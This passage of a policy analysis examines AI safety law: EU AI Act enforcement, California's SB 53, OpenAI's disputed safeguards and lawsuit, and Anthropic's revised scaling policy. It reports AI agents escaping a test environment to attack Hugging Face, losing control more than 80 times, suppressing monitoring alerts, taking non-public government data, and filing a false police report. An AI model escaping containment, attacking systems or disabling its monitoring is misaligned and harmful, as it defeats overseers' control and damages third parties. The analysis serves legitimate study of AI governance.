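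The Commission's power to demand changes is less straightforward. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain more general duties, but that clause does not mention Article 55. A separate clause lets it request mitigation if its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Officials would therefore have to test the model, as well as criticise the tier, to make the company add safeguards by this route. They may also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

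If the company refuses, it can be fined. The AI Office can first discuss the problem with the company in what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding, which would make them harder to revise than a framework.

### Who signed, and what happens to a company that didn't

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the full Code in the summer of 2025. xAI, which had set its thresholds as scores on public benchmarks, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

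Meta must still comply with Article 55 despite refusing to sign the Code. A company that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard (a technical standard drawn up at the Commission's request) must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. It has to explain its own method from scratch, and officials will naturally ask whether it protects people as well as the Code would.

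A company that refuses to sign the Code gains some freedom, because Article 55 neither requires outside evaluators nor sets a minimum time for tests. The company can argue that a strong internal team is enough. The Code's most specific requirements therefore apply only to companies that have volunteered for them. A careless company could refuse to sign and do the least it thinks the Commission will accept, so the Commission's interpretation of "adequate" is especially important for the developers who create the most risk.

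Signing can also affect the size of a fine. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount, but the article does not specify whether they should raise or lower it. An honest effort to follow the Code would presumably reduce the fine, and breaking a signed commitment might increase it.

### Powers and fines since August 2026

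The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Its powers to request information, access models and recall them began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains that developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

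The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. A company that missed a danger despite competent testing would have a good defence, much as it would have had under SB 1047's duty of reasonable care.

For a company with a hypothetical turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, hundreds of times SB 53's maximum for one violation. Suppose the company could save €5 million by skipping a test that Article 55 requires, with a one in twenty chance of being caught and fined. If the fine were more than €100 million, a sixth of the maximum, the company would lose money on average by skipping the test. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is too small to have that effect. The Commission might not impose such a large fine if skipping the test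 hurt nobody, because it must consider how serious the violation was.

In July 2026 the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which sets the procedures for evaluations and fines. It lets officials or independent experts demand the same access to a model that the company's own employees have, including its weights and source code. They can also require the company to turn off logging so it cannot see what they test. California's Attorney General has no comparable powers under SB 53. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

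In an urgent case, the Commission may also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs evidence that appears to show a violation and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the AI Act protects. A developer might challenge this power in court. The Act authorised the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards", and an order blocking a product is arguably more than a procedural arrangement.

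The rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. By early December 2026 they had been in force for less than four months, too short a time for the Commission and the courts to build a body of decisions on what counts as adequate mitigation.

### How firm is a general duty?

Defenders of the European approach can claim that it leaves the details to developers, who know their models best, and so avoids filling the law with technical rules that would soon become outdated. It also lets the EU reject a poor framework, which a transparency-only law does not allow. This is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommended. One of them, Markus Anderljung, helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. He and the other chairs and vice-chairs called the chapter, their own work, "the best framework of its kind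 in the world".

The counterargument is that this system depends on the words "appropriate", "acceptable" and "adequate", which mean only what the regulator is prepared to enforce. If the AI Office accepts every risk tier that comes with a brief, plausible justification, a European developer is nearly as free to choose its own standard as a Californian one. The public would then be worse off than in California, because it would see less of what the company had promised.

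The drafters themselves had doubts about the regulator's capacity. In their July 2025 statement, they praised the AI Office's staff but said there were too few of them. They wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, with much higher pay for technical experts. They also wrote that it was "nobody's job" to follow frontier developments and consider what they meant for the office's work. A regulator in that position would struggle to tell a company with hundreds of researchers that its biological weapons tier is in the wrong place.

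This reply is right about how the duty works, but it is a weaker argument for transparency-only laws than it seems. Any general standard needs someone to interpret it, and SB 1047 would also have depended on a judge's reading of "reasonable". A timid AI Office can become stricter under the existing law after an accident, a change of leadership or a few good hires, whereas California's Attorney General, however capable his staff, cannot be stricter about a weak framework until the legislature amends SB 53. Some European requirements also don't depend on interpretation. For example, a company that releases a covered model without evaluating it has broken the Act, however officials interpret "appropriate".

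Developers can fairly complain about uncertainty, because a company can follow the Code in good faith and still learn that the Commission thinks its tiers are too high. The negligence requirement should protect most such companies from a fine, at least until the Commission has made its view known. To address the uncertainty, the drafters proposed that the AI Office issue continuing guidance and that the Commission review the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

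The Code is also temporary, since companies may rely on it only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A company that complies with such a standard will be legally presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. If the standard sets risk thresholds, developers will lose much of their freedom to choose their own. If it leaves the thresholds to developers, as the Code does, the presumption will make it harder for the AI Office to reject a lax threshold.

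## OpenAI: an alleged broken promise, the Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it by breaking a promise in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the promise. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI under laws much older than SB 53.

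### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, where High is the level below Critical. A model counts as High if it could, for example, automate a whole cyberattack against a reasonably well-defended target.

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, that it had no definitive evidence of this ability. It had tested the model on hacking puzzles, weaknesses in web applications and multi-step operations in a simulated network, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first of its models to pass the threshold on all three. OpenAI considers such results necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it could neither confirm nor rule out that the model was High, and it applied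 the rating as a precaution.

A High rating commits OpenAI to extra safeguards. Some protect against people who misuse the model, and OpenAI wrote that its cybersecurity safeguards were "designed to impede and disrupt threat actors". Others guard against misalignment, which here means that a model acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires these misalignment safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, the watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

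OpenAI replied that it did not need them. It read the clause as covering a model only if high cyber risk comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long stretches. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded to Nolan that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant.

Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and found them unambiguous. He suspected OpenAI of blaming the wording to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor changed it before the release. The Midas Project argued that a company with an unclear rule should clarify it before releasing a model, and that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy anyway. OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

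The point about proof is a good one, because OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies and its own experts' judgment. When it rated the model's hacking ability, it treated "we cannot rule it out" as enough to trigger safeguards. For autonomy, it considered safeguards unnecessary because the model "did not demonstrate" the ability. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, the misalignment safeguards might have applied even on its own reading of the clause. The company also promoted the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks" in the system card, but a model that can work through a long task with a person watching may still be unable to operate alone.

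The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not say whether it was investigating.

### Ambiguity as a defence

Calvin may well be right about the clause, but OpenAI might avoid a penalty under SB 53 if its own reading is merely plausible. An adherence duty turns a company's framework into legal rules, so any unclear sentence in it becomes an unclear rule. Before the state can prove that the company failed to do something, it has to prove that the company had promised to do it. The best evidence of what the sentence meant, such as earlier drafts and emails between the people who wrote it, is in the company's files.

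Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge could read a safety framework the same way, though SB 53 does not require this. Courts are also reluctant to penalise someone under a rule that gave no fair warning of what it required. That defence should be weaker for a company that wrote the rule itself, but the Attorney General would have to persuade the court of this.

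An ambiguous promise protects a company even when everyone knows what the company did. In the earlier example, a company skipped a promised $5 million test. If the state learned of this at once and the promise was clear, the company could expect to pay up to the $1 million maximum. If the wording gave the company an even chance of winning in court, the expected penalty would fall to $500,000, and a busy Attorney General might decide not to sue at all. Whistleblowers and auditors can uncover what a company did, but they can't resolve ambiguity in what it promised.

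An ambiguous promise may look firm until a company has a model to release and explains that it meant something narrower. This differs from a framework that promises only to "consider" testing, where the company openly leaves itself free not to test and an attentive reader can object in advance.

OpenAI explained how it interpreted its framework in the same document that announced the model's rating. SB 53 required nothing more if that explanation only restated what the framework already meant. But if the explanation narrowed the promise, it was arguably a material modification, and OpenAI had 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. Companies therefore have a reason to call any change a clarification. Legislators could remove most of the advantage of doing so by applying clarifications only to models released after the company publishes them.

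Good faith might not protect OpenAI either. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but the duty to follow the framework has no such exception. If a court decided that the clause required the safeguards, OpenAI would have broken the law even if its staff honestly believed it did not.

A conduct duty would have led to a more useful argument. A court applying SB 1047 would have asked whether a careful developer would release a model with these hacking abilities without safeguards against the model's own misconduct. OpenAI might have won, since those safeguards might have been unnecessary if the model could not operate alone for long. But both sides would have had to present evidence about the model, whereas under SB 53 the case could be decided by how the court reads one clause.

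Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The wording matters so much because California sets no minimum for safeguards, so a court that accepted OpenAI's reading would have no other standard in SB 53 to apply to the release.

### Which document is binding

This dispute assumes that the Preparedness Framework is the document SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow, but press accounts conflict on this point. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding under California law. In July, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment rather than a legal requirement.

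Either description could be right. SB 53 binds a large developer to the framework it publishes to satisfy the statute. If OpenAI adopted the Preparedness Framework for that purpose, the clause on misalignment safeguards is enforceable. If it published a separate document, the clause is enforceable only if that document repeats or refers to it. OpenAI's reply in February fits the first possibility better, because the company defended its reading of the clause and said it was confident it complied with SB 53. In Nolan's account, it did not claim that the Preparedness Framework was outside the law. This is weak evidence, because a company can deny a breach without conceding that it owed a duty.

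The distinction matters beyond this case because SB 53 does not stop a company from publishing a thin framework for the state and keeping a more ambitious policy as a voluntary one, which it could break without violating the adherence duty. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to both. OpenAI's spokesperson said in February that GPT-5.3-Codex had "completed our full testing and governance process", which is a statement of fact about how the company manages risk. If the statement was false, it could break SB 53 whichever document was the official framework, unless it was both honest and reasonable. It is harder to show that a broken promise was misleading, because the company may have meant it at the time.

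### The attack on Hugging Face and the reporting threshold

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

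Pho reported that the state considered the attack to be below SB 53's threshold for a critical safety incident. The text of the statute supports that view. Nobody has reported a death, an injury or a catastrophe, so the attack could qualify only if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

The attack does not fit that description well. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, but a model can do that without deceiving anyone. An attack on one company may also fall well short of the scale in California's definition of catastrophic risk. A company would therefore have had a reasonable defence for not filing a report. A determined official could have answered that the same definition covers models that evade their developer's control, and that hundreds of agents attacking a company without human direction make a larger disaster more likely.

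The threshold probably made little difference to what the state learned about this attack, because OpenAI announced it publicly, but it made more difference to other incidents. OpenAI later told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state's complaint describes one incident in June, the month before the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites.

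If SB 53 had required developers to report such near misses, the state might have been warned in time. But it might not have, because a developer can report only what it notices. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. A wider reporting duty would therefore also have needed a duty to monitor, which is a rule about conduct.

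Agent behavior that OpenAI disclosed in early October is closer to the statute's definition. According to the Associated Press, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If the agents did this by deceiving OpenAI, only the last condition, a material increase in catastrophic risk, would remain in doubt.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request addresses a gap in the law, which requires a public report only when a developer releases a model. OpenAI also had less to lose from such a rule than its competitors, because its own incidents were already public.

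### The promise to halt development

The attack also raised the question of whether OpenAI had to stop work on the models involved. Under the Preparedness Framework, when a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

According to Nolan's summary of the framework, a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out an entirely new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

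Calvin thought the unreleased model in the attack "looks awfully like" it met the criteria. Johnston agreed that a plain reading suggested this, but said OpenAI's best defence was that the first route requires the model to find flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack on Hugging Face may not have involved the most severe kind. That defence would not help under the second route, where OpenAI would have to argue that Hugging Face was not a well-defended target, that the attack was not new enough, or that the test had given the agents more than a general goal.

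Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI owed the public a much fuller explanation of the threshold. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about it. The company promised a technical report and said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers.

Even a clear breach of this promise would be difficult to prove. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership reviewed the test results when they decided whether earlier models were High. If they also decide whether a model is Critical, the promise depends on OpenAI's own finding, and an outsider would need test results that only OpenAI has to show that the finding was wrong. Read literally, the promise also lets development resume once OpenAI has "specified" adequate standards in writing, even if no one has built the safeguards they call for.

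The attack was harder to reconcile with OpenAI's argument in February that the misalignment safeguards applied only to a model with both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6, one of the models involved in July, as High in cybersecurity, and the agents reportedly operated on their own for days. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI could reply that the clause covers large-scale internal deployment, not tests, or that it had safeguards and they failed, which would not break a promise only to have them.

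### From investigation to lawsuit

In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack. At the end of that month he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office was also looking into other incidents involving OpenAI's models, and said it was monitoring whether the wider industry complied with California law.

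Less than seven weeks later, on 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* sets out the allegations, all of which the state still has to prove.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards from its most capable models while training and experimenting with them, and that it did this work without proper oversight in a test environment with exploitable flaws. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation, alleging that it answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state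 says it therefore does not know the full extent of the problem.

The lawsuit makes two legal claims, but the first of them rests on two kinds of alleged misconduct.

| What the state alleges | Legal basis | Could the state allege this against a developer that had promised nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI misled customers and the public about the safety of its development and testing | Unfair Competition Law | Only if the developer had misled people in some other way |
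| OpenAI let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission | Unfair Competition Law | Yes |
| OpenAI's unsafe development and testing endanger the public | Public nuisance, under the Civil Code | Yes |

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Misleading statements fit most naturally under "fraudulent", and unsafe testing under "unfair". The Los Angeles Times reports that Bonta's office used both words. A public nuisance harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK reports that the state wants the court to find that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

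Neither of the two claims is brought under SB 53, the state's AI safety law. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance provision instead. A breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because a company that breaks another statute in the course of business has engaged in an unlawful practice. But press accounts of that claim describe misleading statements and unauthorised access, not a breach of an SB 53 framework or a missing incident report. The state's own view of the reporting threshold would have made it hard to bring a claim over a missing report on the Hugging Face attack.

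### What the state is asking for

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, restore money or property it acquired through unfair competition, and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Any money OpenAI had to pay would consist of restitution, surrendered profits and civil penalties, although *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes it as damages.

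The state requests a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. This is far less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million Californian customers and counted each customer as a violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $5 billion. A court is unlikely to go that far, but OpenAI cannot be sure of the upper limit in advance.

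For safety, the order to change practices matters more than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its tests better, monitor its agents or keep certain safeguards in place during experiments. Such an order would impose a conduct duty, but only on one company and only after an attack.

### OpenAI's reply

Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, objected that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading AI laboratories have recognised. He told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions or goals. He also said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to. The state's account of the investigation contradicts this. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a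 "warning shot" and promised to invest significantly more in stopping such behaviour quickly.

Pusateri is right that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Four days before the state sued, Public Citizen and three other groups brought a private lawsuit under the same Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) includes incidents involving Anthropic's models, among them a false report to the Philadelphia police. But a company accused of unsafe testing can't clear itself by showing that its competitors have the same problem. The comparison would hurt OpenAI if careful competitors had contained their agents with ordinary precautions, and if nobody could contain such agents, the state could argue that nobody should have tested them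 in that way.

No court has ruled on either of the state's claims. On 22 November Bonta repeated in his weekly newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### What general law added

When Bonta announced the lawsuit, he summed up his view of the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (quoted by Barmann). SB 53 contains no such rule, but the nuisance claim would impose one, because it applies to a developer regardless of what its framework promises. The claim also covers laboratory tests, which SB 53 addresses mainly through summaries of whatever assessments the developer chooses to make.

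General law also let the Attorney General issue a subpoena and seek an injunction. SB 53 addresses neither, so he would have had few options if the legislature had made it the only law on catastrophic risk from AI. The statute instead preserves remedies under other laws, and that clause has turned out to be one of its more important ones. A federal act that displaced state nuisance and consumer protection claims, as well as state AI laws, would remove those remedies.

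People who think AI needs no special safety law could point to this case, since California has applied old statutes to a new kind of incident within four months. That argument depends heavily on the outcome of the case. The state has to convince a court that attacks on a few organisations show a danger to a considerable number of people, and it relies partly on harm that has not happened, such as interference with power grids and hospital systems. OpenAI can answer that it has since strengthened its safeguards and that a court should not restrict research because of an imagined disaster. There is also no settled practice for testing dangerous agents that judges could use to assess OpenAI's conduct. The lack of a settled practice was also the main objection to SB 1047's duty of reasonable care.

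If California won, other developers would learn that OpenAI's precautions in July 2026 were inadequate, but they might not learn what would have been enough. Under SB 1047, an agency would at least have issued annual guidance on that question.

General law also depends on an official willing to use it. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but another Attorney General might hesitate to sue a company so important to the state's finances, particularly before an attack has made headlines.

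### Published promises as evidence

OpenAI's public assurances are central to the claim that it misled people. The California Department of Justice alleges that the company told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure test environments. The state contrasts these assurances with its account of the incident, in which agents escaped unnoticed and OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim. It also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the state proves this, the policies would be evidence of what OpenAI itself considered necessary, which could support the claims of both unfair conduct and deception.

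SB 53 deserves only limited credit for this evidence. According to the state, OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and repeatedly assured people that it had safeguards, so it did not need a statute to make it speak publicly about either. Much of what the state knows about the attack and the later incidents came from Hugging Face, from reports OpenAI chose to publish and from OpenAI's answers to the Attorney General. None of these sources depended on a critical safety incident report under SB 53.

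A disclosure duty could matter more in future, because lawsuits like this one give companies a reason to say less. The private plaintiffs quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite the company's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They use such warnings as evidence that developers knew the danger. SB 53 limits how little a large developer can say, because the developer must publish something on every required topic and may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.

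A company can still choose its words with a future lawsuit in mind. If a company that had promised only to "consider" testing had run the July experiment, Bonta would have found few assurances to call misleading, and the company could have shown that it followed its framework. But his claims about unauthorised access and public nuisance would have been as strong as they are against OpenAI.

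## Anthropic and others: changing a framework instead of breaking it

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a model in breach of a clause that was still in its framework. If OpenAI had published a version without that clause a week before the release, the group would have had no breach to allege. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a much bigger commitment, to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models, before it ever had to keep or break it. Anthropic made the change openly, with a long explanation, and SB 53 did not prevent it.

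### The cheapest way out of a promise

A developer can change the framework it has to follow. The company that promised a $5 million test can run the test, skip it and risk a penalty, or remove the promise from its framework. If it publishes the revised framework with the justification that SB 53 requires within 30 days, it can lawfully skip the test. Changing the framework takes some staff time and may draw criticism.

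A heavier penalty would not stop a developer from changing its framework to avoid a violation. If California raised the maximum to $100 million, the company would be much less likely to skip the test while the promise stood, but it could delete the promise as easily as before. The duty therefore mainly catches developers that forget a promise, run out of time to change it, or disagree with the state about what it meant. Any careful developer could revise its framework once and be in the same position as the company with the one-page framework.

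Publicity is the main remaining deterrent. Staff, customers and journalists can object to a weaker promise, but only if they notice it.

### The pause commitment before 2026

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if it could not meet the level a model required. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

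The commitment was weaker than it sounded. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, from October 2024, extended this exception to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Version 2.0 also replaced one promise to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Anthropic did not mention this replacement in its account of the revision, according to *Silent Revision*.

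### What version 3.0 changed

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay its work in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if even one competitor has such a model and can't make that argument.

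| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | No training or deployment, subject to the exception for competitors | Delay only in the two situations above |
| Safeguards already in place (ASL-3) | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft of weights by states | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| First threshold for automated AI research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model that can double the pace of AI progress |
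| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic's change to its threshold for automated research shows how a company can revise a promise before it has to keep it. Under version 2.2, if a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had mitigated the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. It published a report on possible sabotage by the model the same day, so it was not simply ignoring the risk. But two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold and kept only the higher one, which eliminated a duty that had seemed about to apply.

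### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main stated reason is that its restraint achieves little if competitors do not share it. It argues that if one company paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that company would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

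This argument depends on how others respond to a pause. In the earlier example, five developers had a combined catastrophe risk of about 13.5% a year. If one of the four careful developers stops, the total falls only to 12.7%. If its customers and researchers then move to the careless developer and raise its risk from 10% to 11%, the total becomes 13.6%, slightly higher than before the pause. But Williams and Freund point out that a pause would also have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act. If it led a government to halve the careless developer's risk, the total would fall to 7.8%. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, so the argument gives a reason to doubt the value of a unilateral pause but doesn't prove that one would be useless.

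Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons: it found its thresholds hard to apply, the political climate is hostile to regulation, and a single company may be unable to build some safeguards. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. As an example of a safeguard that may be out of reach, it quotes the research organisation RAND, which calls its highest security standard, SL5, "currently not possible".

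That example supports less than it seems to, because the security standard that Anthropic moved from its commitments to its industry recommendations was SL4, one level lower. Williams and Freund also argue, more convincingly, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have triggered a very expensive safeguard or a pause.

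### What Anthropic added, and what critics said

Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it believes the benefits justify the risk. The reports cover released models and some internal ones, including any that do large-scale research without human involvement. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

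Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it grades itself on but does not commit to meeting. By April 2026 it had achieved two of them, launching its "moonshot" security research projects and completing an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but later viewed it more favourably. They still thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting such risks in a report would cause much less outcry than breaking a promise to pause. Some people had believed the commitment was binding and stopped trusting the company. Other developers might copy the weaker promises without the added reporting. Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.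 Version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic judges that it has redacted the report significantly. In April, version 3.2 let the Trust request a review in other cases.

They also argue that if the problem is collective action, then by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic partly agrees. It wrote in version 3.0 of the RSP that the best solution was probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments were adequate, which would be a conduct duty. In a federal policy proposal, Anthropic says that Congress should not override state law without a rigorous federal regime, and it lists testing for catastrophic risk and licensing evaluators among that regime's possible functions. Its case for revising the RSP is therefore also a case against relying on developers'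 own promises, because a company that competition keeps from being more careful than its rivals needs a law that holds all of them to the same standard.

### The framework that SB 53 enforces

The pause commitment was probably never enforceable under SB 53, because it was in Anthropic's RSP and not in the document the company designated as its framework under the law. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and said the RSP would remain "our voluntary safety policy". Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

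The adherence duty therefore applies to the Compliance Framework, and not to promises that appear only in the RSP.

The Compliance Framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers by capability and describes Anthropic's safeguards, how it protects model weights and how it responds to incidents. It covers more kinds of danger than version 3.0 of the RSP, which has no threshold for cyberattacks or for radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic set out the conditional promises to delay, the Roadmap and the new Risk Reports in the RSP.

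Changes to the voluntary policy can still affect the enforceable one. Anthropic revised the Compliance Framework three times in its first seven months. The first revision came six days after version 3.0 of the RSP and changed the risk tiers in all four categories, which by then included harmful manipulation. Anthropic changed the tier for automated research again in June and in July. The July change was explicitly meant to match a new version of the RSP. *Silent Revision* found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts from the website that hosts the framework. The changelog doesn't show whether the tiers became stricter or looser, so an outsider could not check.

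Anthropic had welcomed SB 53 because it would ensure that developers could not abandon their transparency practices "quietly". A company that stopped publishing a framework altogether would owe a penalty, but it could more easily drop an individual threshold quietly. However, Anthropic promised in the Compliance Framework to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. SB 53 requires only the justification, but because it also requires Anthropic to follow its own framework, the state can enforce the changelog promise too, at least until Anthropic removes it.

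OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, which may explain the conflicting press accounts of whether its Preparedness Framework was binding.

### Counting the changes

For *Silent Revision*, Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, by which he meant any statement of what the company must, will or may do.

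Zhu looked in the newer version for each commitment from the older one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. He also recorded new commitments. He counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, he counted it as weakened.

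He then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of each change. Three examples show how this worked:

- Meta's changelog said that its response to a "high" risk had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Zhu counted this change as announced.
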